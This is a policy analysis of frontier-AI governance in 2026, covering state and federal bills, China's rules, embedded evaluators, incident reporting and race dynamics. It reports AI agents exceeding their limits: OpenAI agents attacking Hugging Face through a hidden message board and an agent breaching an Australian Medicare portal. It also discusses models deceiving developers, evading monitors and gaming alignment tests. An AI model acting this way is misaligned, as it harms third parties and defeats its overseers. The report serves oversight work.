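The law's definition of an incident leaves another gap. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the California and New York definitions generally require actual harm, such as death, injury or loss of property, although they also cover a model that deceives its developer to evade controls. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so in California a similar attack would probably count as an incident only if the agents had deceived their developer in a way that showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

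New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It is similar to California's law, but gives companies only 72 hours to report an incident and creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee the companies. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The legislature's original bill would also have banned companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed this ban, which was the only part of the bill that could have kept a model off the market.

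Illinois passed the third law, SB 315, in 2026. It follows the same pattern but also requires outside audits, which California does not. An auditor can check whether a company is following its framework, but a company with a weak framework can still pass.

### China

The technical standards behind China's security assessment for public chatbots do cover training. Before using a source of training data, a developer must examine a sample and reject the source if more than 5% of the material is illegal or harmful. The developer must also test the finished service on a bank of at least 2,000 questions and get acceptable answers at least 90% of the time.

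These standards mainly cover content, including political content that the government forbids. A developer could meet all of them and still train a model that was expert at hacking, or let its agents work without supervision.

Since September 2025, China has also required companies to label AI-generated text, images, audio and video. Material that might mislead people must carry a visible notice, and companies must also put a hidden label in the file's data. The labels help people recognize fakes but don't affect how developers train models. Regulators can issue warnings, order corrections and suspend a service, and they can impose fines under China's cybersecurity and data laws.

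### What Washington has done without a new law

President Biden's 2023 executive order required companies to tell the Commerce Department when they planned a training run above 10²⁶ FLOP, how they would protect the model's weights, and what their safety tests had found. It did not require them to get approval. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025.

Around the start of June 2026, Trump signed an executive order that set up voluntary reviews of new frontier models by federal agencies, according to a report carried by ArcaMax. That summer, federal intervention led to the suspension of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 and delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6. The government intervened after all three models had been trained.

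According to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) in *The strongest AI bills yet*, by December developers in practice needed the administration's approval to release an advanced model. An informal system can act faster than a new agency, but a company can't tell in advance what standard its model has to meet, and may suspect officials of favoring a rival. In a close race, delaying one company's model by a month gives its rivals a month's advantage.

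On September 29, Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" being the president's new official term for AI). The signers were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control:

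1. The company monitors its models' abilities and alignment during training and deployment, and ensures that they do not hack into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator checks the controls independently.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the people doing all of this.

The first layer explicitly covers training, which the state laws barely address. But the accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. The vice president presented it as an example of how the administration prefers to work with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

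The accord allows that laws may eventually follow. Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start", and Trump's adviser David Sacks praised the companies for "accepting responsibility", as Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

A few days later the president announced a new body to handle the issue, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026). Hashim and colleagues report that the force has since given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors. This sets a deadline for the accord's third layer. A company that missed it would risk the president's anger, and perhaps a slower review of its next model, but the accord does not provide for a fine.

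### Should federal law override the states?

A federal law can override state laws on the same subject, which lawyers call preemption. Supporters of a single national law say that companies can't sensibly follow dozens of different rulebooks. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, wrote in Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* that the risks of AI "don't stop at state lines".

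Opponents fear that Congress will cancel the states' rules and put little in their place. The consumer group Public Citizen made this argument in *Obernolte-Trahan Bill Strips States Authority to Protect Consumers, Workers, and Children* (2026), pointing out that the federal government had repeatedly failed to pass meaningful protections. So far, the only American laws specifically on frontier development are state laws.

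Trump tried to discourage state laws with a December 2025 executive order that threatened to withhold federal funds from states that regulated AI. An executive order can put pressure on a state, but it takes Congress or a court to cancel the state's law. *Murphy, Schatz Introduce Legislation to Reverse Trump's State AI Law Moratorium*, from the office of Sen. Chris Murphy, describes a bill that two Democratic senators introduced in response to repeal the order.

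On June 4, 2026, Obernolte and Trahan released a 269-page draft bill that would have overridden some state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The override covered only laws on developing AI models, so states could still have regulated how people use AI. The draft relied on private audits after training and gave no federal agency the power to veto a release, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*. LawAI, a legal research group, opposed the draft as written but thought a version with a narrower override and stronger federal powers would be "an excellent first step".

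The two representatives made changes in roughly that direction when they introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. The bill added emergency federal powers and would override only new state duties on catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. The sponsors named the laws of California, New York and Illinois as targets. The narrower override would be permanent, though, and the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objected to restricting the states indefinitely.

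Political opinion then turned against overriding state AI laws at all. In the first week of December, Hashim and colleagues counted three serious bills on frontier AI in Congress, none of which would override stronger state laws. They call this "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable". The shift may not last, because the Senate's Republican leader, John Thune, has been negotiating a separate bill that would override state AI laws. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported on those talks in September, when the negotiators had published no text.

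A federal minimum that states may exceed addresses the problem of competition better than either leaving regulation to the states or barring them from adding to federal rules. No state could attract developers by setting weaker rules, and a state that thought Congress had done too little could still require more. The drawback is that companies would have to follow several sets of rules.

### The bills in Congress

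All three main bills would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. They differ most in how early the government could act and what it would have to prove. The table compares them with an older bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal and the draft that Anthropic circulated in October.

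| Proposal | Power to block a model | Earliest stage covered | Effect on state law |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Trahan) | In the July text, the commerce secretary may suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk | Development | The July text overrode the main state laws; the revised bill leaves stronger ones in place |
| SAFE AI Act draft (Beyer, Jacobs, Maloy) | The commerce secretary may block an unacceptably dangerous model, and may issue emergency orders to halt one | Development, through limits on how fast capabilities grow | States may adopt stronger protections |
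| MONITOR Act (Schiff) | A developer needs approval before it releases an advanced model | Release | Leaves stronger state laws in place |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | A developer must take part in a federal testing program before release | Release | Contains no override |
| Anthropic's leaked draft | The government must show a court that a catastrophic risk is imminent | Release or use | Overrides some state laws, in wording that Anthropic promised to revise |

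The July version of the FRONTIER Act had six sponsors, three from each party, and went to two House committees, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). On November 19, Trahan released a summary of a revised version in a statement carried by Targeted News Service, with the full text to follow. Obernolte has not formally joined the new version.

The July bill sorts developers into three levels, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. Anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP must publish a report when releasing it and tell the government about critical incidents. Developers that also have more than $50 million in revenue and have spent at least $1 billion on AI development in three years must publish a safety framework, follow it and undergo a yearly audit. Those with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending must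 also give a licensed outside evaluator access to their records at any time. The penalty for each violation is up to $1 million a day.

The two higher levels require revenue as well as spending, so a laboratory with $20 billion from investors and no product to sell would stay in the lowest level. It would not need a framework or an auditor, even if it trained the most powerful model in the world.

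Unlike the state laws, the July bill would let the commerce secretary stop training. Its text, *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), published by the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, defines catastrophic risk as the risk that the "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a model leads to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. If the secretary judges such a risk imminent, a provisional order can suspend work on the model for up to 45 days. A final order lasts 90 days, and the secretary can renew it only by making a new finding. The developer can demand a quick hearing, at which the secretary has to justify the order. The penalty for disobeying an order is up to $10 million a day, and deliberate disobedience is a crime.

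The bill would also make these orders the only way for the federal government to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Besides giving officials new powers, it would therefore end some of the improvising of summer 2026.

Except in such an emergency, the July bill lets developers decide whether to release a risky model. Americans for Responsible Innovation objected that companies, which have a strong incentive to release, would weigh the risks and benefits themselves. Even a developer that weighed them honestly could accept too much risk, because it would bear only part of the harm. The revised bill still has no binding federal safety standards, which makes it the least prescriptive of the three.

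Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy published an outline of the **SAFE AI Act** on November 19 and a full discussion draft about two weeks later. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the three bills. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them internally or released them. Models would have to meet government standards, and developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against other people.

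The draft would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) make companies set and obey "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities", or on the resources they put into developing frontier models. CAISI could also require a specified level of human oversight, and so could in effect forbid fully automated AI research. No earlier bill had directly addressed the pace of development or recursive self-improvement.

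Most of these powers would not start until 18 months after the bill became law, although the commerce secretary could issue emergency halt orders almost at once. Claude's share of Anthropic's research grew so quickly in 2026 that much less human oversight might remain by the time CAISI could require it. But a new agency needs time to hire people who can judge a frontier model, and if it wrote the standards in a hurry, companies might easily meet them without becoming safer.

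Maloy's support gives the bill a chance of winning votes from both parties, though one Republican is far from a majority. In the announcement from Rep. Sara Jacobs's office, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Maloy stresses clear rules, an outside check on companies' work and room for Utah to set its own safeguards. Jacobs calls the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling".

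Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the **MONITOR Act** on December 3, according to Targeted News Service. The bill would create a true licensing system, in which a developer could not release an advanced model until the regulator approved it. Independent organizations would test the models, as in the FRONTIER Act. In September, in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) had praised the idea of independent monitors inside AI companies and argued that the law should require them everywhere.

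Requiring a licence to release a model gives the regulator more control over what reaches customers than an emergency power does, because the developer has to justify the release beforehand. It offers less protection against accidents like those of 2026, which happened during tests inside the companies. It might even lengthen the time a developer keeps a powerful model in-house, using it to help build the next one while waiting for approval.

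Senators Hawley, a Republican, and Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed a bill in 2025 that would have the Energy Department test advanced models before release. A company that released a model without taking part would owe at least $1 million a day. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* notes that the department already runs some of the world's most powerful supercomputers and has national security experience, though it is unusual for an energy agency to approve products. Within 360 days, the department would have to recommend a permanent system of oversight based on its test results.

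Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to ban superintelligence. Under a ban, the government would not have to decide, model by model, whether the precautions are good enough. But it would have to say in advance which systems counted as superintelligent, and stop developers before they built one. That would require close supervision of training, so the government would still need the inspectors and measurements that the other bills propose.

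On October 16, Politico published a confidential draft of Anthropic's proposed AI safety law. It would let the government block a model only if there were a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The Brussels Times' *Anthropic to put forward AI safety law* (2026) lists biological weapons, cyberattacks and a model escaping its developer's control as the three dangers that would count.

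Under the draft bill described in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), outside evaluators would register with the Commerce Department but would not need a licence. AI companies could pay them as long as the fee did not depend on the result, and an evaluator who found an imminent danger would have 72 hours to report it. The fee rule would stop a company from paying for a good grade, but evaluators would still know that a bad grade might lose them the next contract.

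Anthropic's draft defines catastrophe in almost the same way as the July FRONTIER Act. Under the FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary could act first and justify the order afterwards, whereas Anthropic's draft would require the government to go to court before it could block anything. The delay from going to court matters when agents are already loose. In July, twelve days passed after the agents' second message board appeared before OpenAI realized that the agents were probably behind the attack on Hugging Face.

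Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the draft might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today, and that passing it could prevent stronger laws later. Anthropic answered that the bill reflected proposals it had made publicly since June. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that after the criticism the company admitted the section on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. Requiring the government to go to court first protects developers if it tries to block a model for political reasons. That worry is realistic when officials are already holding up releases without a published standard.

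None of these proposals is close to becoming law. The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then will lapse, though sponsors can reintroduce their bills in the new Congress.

### What these rules do about competition

Rules that apply to every large developer relieve some competitive pressure, even if they are mild. When all of them have to write a safety report, none falls behind the others by writing one. The same is true of testing a model or protecting its weights, to the extent that the law specifies how much a company has to do.

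American state laws mostly don't specify which safeguards a developer must have. California's law, for example, does not forbid the clause in OpenAI's policy that lets it lower its safeguards when a rival is less careful. Each company could therefore lower its own safeguards in response to the others, publish the change and stay within the law.

The penalties are also small compared with what a company might gain by hurrying. For a developer with $50 billion in annual revenue, California's $1 million penalty is about ten minutes' revenue, and the European maximum would be $1.5 billion, or about eleven days' revenue. A fine that size could deter a company from hiding an accident, but a developer that expects a short lead to decide the race might still risk it.

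No current law limits how fast a company may advance. The proposed Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would have CAISI track to what extent AI systems develop their own successors. It responds to the petition by AI employees for a way to slow down, which more than 1,300 people have signed, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides. The bill would give the government better information about the race but would not slow it.

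The state legislators who wrote the three existing laws have said that those laws are not enough. *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, September 3, 2026) called on all frontier developers to immediately agree on a common pace of development that outsiders could verify. The legislators expected AI to advance faster than governments could act, and thought coordinated pacing was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe. But antitrust law makes this kind of agreement between competitors risky, and the statement offers no legal protection to companies that enter one.

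Of the three main bills, only the SAFE AI Act would give an agency, CAISI, the power to set the pace of AI development for every company the bill covers. To use that power, CAISI would need to know how capable each company's unreleased models were and how much of the company's research those models were doing. At present, it would have to get most of this information from the companies themselves.

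## How could shared standards, outside inspection and shared information help?

An agency that relies on companies' own accounts can't easily tell a careful developer from one that only writes well about safety, and neither can a rival deciding whether to be careful itself. Common standards, outside inspectors and shared information would each ease a different part of this problem, and companies can start on all three before a law requires it.

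A common standard removes the advantage of doing less safety work than competitors. If all developers have to run the same tests, they don't need to trust each other, but someone has to enforce the standard.

Inspection lets a careful developer show rivals that it is careful. In the worked example where each developer loses 200 in an accident, being careful is the better choice only for a developer that is more than 74% sure its rival is careful too. Suppose a developer starts out 50% sure, and an inspector passes 95% of careful companies and 20% of hasty ones. If the rival passes, the developer's confidence rises to 83% (0.475 ÷ 0.575), which is enough to make being careful the better choice. If the inspector instead passes half of the hasty companies, confidence rises only to 66%, which is below the threshold, so both developers may still rush.

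Shared information lets one company avoid a mistake that another has already made. But reporting a failure hurts the company that does it and benefits everyone else. Marina Zhang and Yuejin Du add, in the University of Technology Sydney's *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (2026), that a report may expose weaknesses to attackers. Each company would therefore like its rivals to report more than it does.

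### What a standard has to specify

A standard should be clear enough that two inspectors with opposite views about AI would agree on which developers had met it. To be that clear, it has to specify a test, a pass mark, a deadline for passing and a consequence for failing.

A rule like "Developers must monitor their agents adequately" does none of this. A binding version might require outside testers to make 300 attempts to sneak a forbidden action past the monitor before a new model gets access to company systems. If any attempt succeeded, the model would stay isolated until the developer had fixed the monitor and passed a new test. The number of attempts matters because a monitor that misses 1% of forbidden actions has a 37% chance of catching all of 100 attempts, but only a 5% chance of catching all of 300.

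If a standard is vague, each company can choose the cheapest interpretation, and a company that chooses a stricter one is still at a disadvantage. Most current standards leave this choice open. The European Code of Practice comes closest to a common standard, but it lets each signer decide how much risk is acceptable. Under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, a company can be certified for having sound procedures, regardless of what its models can do.

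Better drafting can't solve all of this. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that nobody has a settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to escape human control. Companies report scores on alignment tests, but training may have taught the models only to do well on those tests. Cotra worries that talk of auditing and verifying is premature, because companies don't yet make standardized claims that an auditor could check.

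This is a serious objection to a pass mark for alignment. It matters much less for security and containment, where an inspector can find out whether agents in a test can reach the internet, or how long the company takes to stop them. Regulators could start with standards for security and containment while researchers work on the harder measurements.

### The Paris Call

On November 9, 2026, French President Emmanuel Macron hosted a meeting that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Six governments and ten companies signed on the first day, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), and the list stayed open. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published a day later, lists nine governments and nine companies. Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone had joined France, Canada, Finland,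 Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain, and the Japanese company Sakana AI was no longer listed.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed the Paris Call. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not, although US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussions (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*). Neither list includes xAI. The declaration therefore covers two of the four leading American developers and none in China.

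The signers promise to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models and to publish the non-sensitive results in a standard format. Developers promise to have ways of shutting down models under their control, "including during training and internal use". Governments promise confidential channels for whistleblowers.

Most of these promises lack the details that would make them binding. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements", so a company could keep that promise without changing anything. The shutdown promise requires a company to have a switch but doesn't specify when the company must use it. The signers also commit to "strict compliance" with standards that national authorities have set or recognized, which means little where no such standards exist.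 On serious incidents, they recognize the value of better reporting and of exploring whether a new mechanism would help. The declaration sets no shared limits on risk, and the French AI safety group CeSIA said that it lacked teeth.

The declaration could still be useful. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, companies made similarly loose promises to publish safety frameworks. Many did, and legislators later built on those frameworks. If the Paris signers publish test results in one format, outsiders will find it easier to compare companies. But the declaration doesn't reassure a developer worried about Google or xAI, because neither company signed it.

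### Evaluators inside the companies

An embedded evaluator works inside an AI company and can observe a model during training and talk to the people who decide what happens next. Previously, outside testers had a few weeks to examine a nearly finished model. Amodei made embedded evaluators the first step of his plan for pacing frontier AI development, because companies can't trust each other's promises to slow down unless someone checks that they are kept.

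Anthropic began giving six METR employees inside access in October 2026. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some safety information would help attackers or is commercially sensitive, so the company shows it to evaluators, who publish their reasoned conclusions. The six have company hardware, desks and access to roughly the same systems as Anthropic's own risk staff, according to 春夏冬's Japanese-language report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (2026). They can't see customer data, legally privileged documents or the design of the models. Anthropic thinks that a leak of the design would do a lot of damage and that evaluators seldom need to know the design to judge risk.

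METR can publish its analysis without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can remove information in categories agreed in advance, and it has the final say on what falls into them. METR can then tell the public whether it thought a removal was justified and how much access it had. Evaluators at the lowest of Anthropic's three levels of access see only what the company chooses to show them and need its permission to publish.

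OpenAI's program is narrower. On November 16, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each group works within an agreed scope. For example, Transluce has six weeks on site to examine how well OpenAI's own alignment tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task as intended), according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. The assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

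In the principles it issued in September, the company had already asked for time to fix problems before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). A delay makes sense when an assessor finds a flaw that attackers could exploit. There is much less reason to delay publishing a conclusion that the company is taking too much risk, particularly if it is about to release a model.

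Altman had pledged in September that OpenAI would match Anthropic's offer of employee-level access. Many AI safety researchers think the pilot falls far short of this pledge, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees that it doesn't meet the pledge, but welcomes the choice of assessors and hopes the pilot will lead to something broader.

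A narrow scope helps an assessor answer one question well in six weeks. But an assessor who studied only OpenAI's alignment tests might never have seen the message board that OpenAI's agents used before they attacked Hugging Face.

### What the evaluators have found

METR has already disagreed with Anthropic in public. In October it reviewed the company's August assessment of the danger from misaligned models. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. It also doubted that Anthropic's methods would reliably have detected a high risk. Unpublished examples of past misbehavior led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than its public assessment suggested. Under the older terms that applied, Anthropic could have blocked the review, but the company removed nothing from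 it.

The next disagreement concerned how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. In the public version of its August report, Anthropic described the speed-up as significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". It was less certain in the private version, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). Its central estimate there was just below two, which it thought more likely too high than too low, but it also considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated from the private data that one of the main indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the mid-July models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold. Without an outside reader, the public would not have known how close the estimate was to two.

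METR's larger assessment of the speed-up, published the same day, shows the limits of this arrangement. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks on it and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic could redact any non-public information, a wider right than it described in its October announcement. It redacted heavily, which it said was to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers at least know what kind of evidence is missing.

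### Are they like bank examiners?

Amodei and Anthropic compare embedded evaluators to the government examiners who work inside the largest banks. The comparison is weaker for the evaluators' power, but it holds for their access. Banks, like AI companies, understand their own risks better than outsiders do, and an examiner on the premises can narrow that gap.

| | METR at Anthropic | Assessors at OpenAI | Examiners at a large US bank |
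|---|---|---|---|
| What they may see | Nearly everything Anthropic's own risk staff see | Material on an agreed subject | Any of the bank's records |
| What they may publish | Their own analysis, without approval | Their own analysis, possibly after a delay | Almost nothing about an individual bank |
| What the company may remove | Information in agreed categories | Confidential information | Nothing |
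| Who can end the arrangement | Anthropic | OpenAI | Not the bank |
| Can they force a change? | No | No | Their agency can |

Embedded evaluators can tell the public what they find, which is one advantage over bank examiners, who report confidentially to an agency. But that agency can order a bank to change, whereas METR can only hope that publicity embarrasses Anthropic into acting.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, Anthropic can revoke METR's authority at any time, and METR isn't independent. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research center with some of them. Gyges thinks many of the staff would have to step aside under the rules for financial auditors.

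METR's published criticism of Anthropic suggests that these ties haven't silenced it. Few people understand frontier models well, so any competent evaluator will probably have friends at the companies. But METR's good conduct so far can't replace rules on conflicts of interest, which would also protect its findings from suspicion.

A large staff and legal power don't guarantee that inspection will work. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises the largest American banks, had about 65 examiners inside JPMorgan Chase in 2012, but the bank lost about $6 billion that year on trades by its London office. Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors had legal power over it, but 31 of their findings were unresolved when it collapsed in 2023. An evaluation team of six with no legal power will miss things too, and someone else has to act on what it finds.

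Bank examiners are independent even though banks fund them. Nearly all of the US Comptroller of the Currency's money comes from fees on banks, but a bank can't withhold its fee after a bad report. For a time, American lenders could partly escape this constraint by switching to a type of licence that came with a different supervisor. The mortgage lender Countrywide did this in 2007, the year before Bank of America rescued it, and Congress later abolished the supervisor Countrywide had chosen.

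METR took no payment from Anthropic for its assessment, though it used the company's models for free. Anthropic directly pays Accenture, a consulting firm that also evaluates it. Accenture and Anthropic each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there is no settled system for funding evaluators or standard for what they should see. Anthropic would prefer a shared fund or public money in the long run, but neither exists yet.

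An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that it matters a great deal who chooses and pays inspectors. Factories there chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors tended to report levels just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the state's regulator on a two-year trial. For some factories, they assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report a violation as legal, and their factories reduced their pollution. A government could similarly pay AI evaluators from a levy on developers and have an agency assign them.

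Evaluators also create a new security risk. METR now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it can compare their precautions, but a leak could expose one company's secrets to the other. Anthropic requires METR to keep the embedded team separate from its other staff. METR (2026) explained in February that it already used codenames for unreleased models and let only the researchers on an evaluation see a model's answers. In March attackers stole a key that let them use public models at METR's expense, and in May they tried to reach internal data through a system that METR had exposed by mistake. METR (2026) believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but called both incidents near-misses.

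### The cost of silence

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government did not learn of the break-in until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

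For about three months, OpenAI did not warn the government that it should check what the agent had seen or close the route it had used. The attack on Hugging Face happened during those months. A report in June that OpenAI's agents were attacking real websites could have given other organizations a reason to check their systems and other developers a reason to check their tests.

A reporting deadline would have helped only once OpenAI noticed the breach. If its staff discovered it late, the company needed better monitoring first. American state laws might not have required a report anyway, since they generally require one only after actual harm. Because the victim was in another country, a report to an American agency would have reached the Australian government only if that agency had passed it on.

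Companies have a reason not to disclose incidents, because one that searches its records and publishes ten looks more dangerous than one that never searched. Requiring every developer to report incidents weakens this disincentive, especially if regulators treat promptly reported incidents more leniently than concealed ones.

### What aviation does with its mistakes

On December 1, 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood a controller's clearance and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United had warned its own pilots, but there was no system for passing the warning on to TWA's pilots.

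The US government responded with a confidential reporting system, which opened in 1976. Pilots, controllers and mechanics send their reports to NASA, the space agency, rather than the aviation regulator. NASA removes the names and publishes the lessons. If a pilot breaks a rule by accident and reports it within ten days, the regulator normally waives the penalty. The waiver doesn't cover crimes or accidents. A separate agency, the National Transportation Safety Board, investigates accidents. It decides for itself what to examine and publishes what it thinks caused each accident.

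AI has no equivalent of either body. OpenAI decided which weeks METR could examine after the Hugging Face attack, whereas an accident board would have decided that itself. A confidential system for near-misses would let employees report problems without waiting for their managers. The two people who warned OpenAI's executives about poor monitoring could have told an outside body, which would have known whether staff at other companies had the same worry.

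The comparison with aviation is limited because AI incident reports can contain more commercially and technically sensitive details. A full account of an AI incident may show competitors how a company trains its models or show attackers which flaw to exploit, whereas a report about a misread clearance gives a competing airline no commercial advantage. An AI reporting body would therefore need technical staff who could remove such details and still leave a useful lesson, and it might have to warn affected companies before telling the public.

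### Methods, threats and the existing channels

Safety methods are among the easiest things to share. A better test for deception helps every developer that uses it, and a company gives up little of its lead by publishing one. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic said such tests improve when organizations share what they learn, because "no single research team can explore the full space" of useful ideas.

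Warnings about threats, such as a new way to break into a common program, must reach the right people quickly. Confidentiality agreements can hinder this. JPMorganChase was the only bank among the named launch partners that Anthropic allowed to look for software flaws with Claude Mythos Preview. Smaller banks often run the same software, but American Banker's *Anthropic frees Mythos partners to share cyber findings* reports that JPMorganChase could formally share its findings with them only after Anthropic relaxed its terms.

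AI companies exchange some of this information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Amazon and Meta joined later. In March 2025 the members agreed to tell each other about flaws in their models, attacks on them and worrying new abilities. This gives competitors a regular, private way to warn one another. But the members control what they share, and the public sees little of it. As of spring 2026, neither xAI nor any Chinese developer had joined.

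Governments formed their own network in November 2024, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its founding members included the United States, Britain, Japan and the European Union, but not China. The institutes run joint tests to learn whether teams in different countries get the same result from the same model. A common standard needs such tests, because it would mean little if a model passed in London and failed in Tokyo. But the network has no inspectors and can't compel a company to hand over a model.

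The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up their own channel for AI incidents. It would mainly help prevent dangerous misunderstandings. If escaped AI agents from an American company broke into a Chinese power grid, Chinese officials might mistake it for an attack by the American government. American officials could call quickly to explain what had happened, which could help both sides stop the agents. Zhang and Du argue that such narrow cooperation is in the United States' interest even if it doesn't trust China or slow its own developers, because an incident can spread through software and supply chains that both countries use.

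A hotline works only if someone answers, and in February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence ministry declined a call from the American defence secretary. An AI hotline also needs technical experts at both ends. The two sides should agree in advance which events require a call, so that officials don't have to debate whether to admit a problem while agents are still spreading.

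### When information makes a race worse

Knowing a rival's capabilities can make a race more dangerous. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, two evenly matched teams have more reason to cut corners once they learn how close they are. METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before is an important warning to the public, but it also gives OpenAI and Google a reason to hurry.

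News that Anthropic is moving faster may put pressure on a rival, but details of how it does so would let the rival copy the method. This supports Anthropic's stated reason for its redactions. However, the same reason could be used to withhold evidence that is merely embarrassing, and only METR and Anthropic know what the redacted passages contain.

Cotra, by contrast, argues for openness. Researchers can't develop good safety standards if they have to rely on the private judgment of a few evaluators, because nobody else can find the mistakes in it. The conflict is smaller for evidence about failures and safeguards. An account of how agents evaded a monitor helps other developers build better monitors but is little help in training a stronger model.

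Companies could publish their incidents, safety methods and the results of tests of their precautions, after a short delay where attackers might benefit. They could show the details of unreleased capabilities only to evaluators and a regulator. Even a confidential report to a government carries a risk, because officials who want their country to win may urge their developers to go faster if they learn that the lead is narrow.

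## How could development be slowed by agreement, and compliance checked?

Developers can meet a common standard, admit inspectors and report their accidents, and still race as fast as before. To slow the race, they or their governments would have to agree on a limit and be able to check that everyone kept to it. Calls for such an agreement have become much more specific since 2023, and some now come from the heads of the companies that would have to slow down.

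### From a six-month pause to a speed limit

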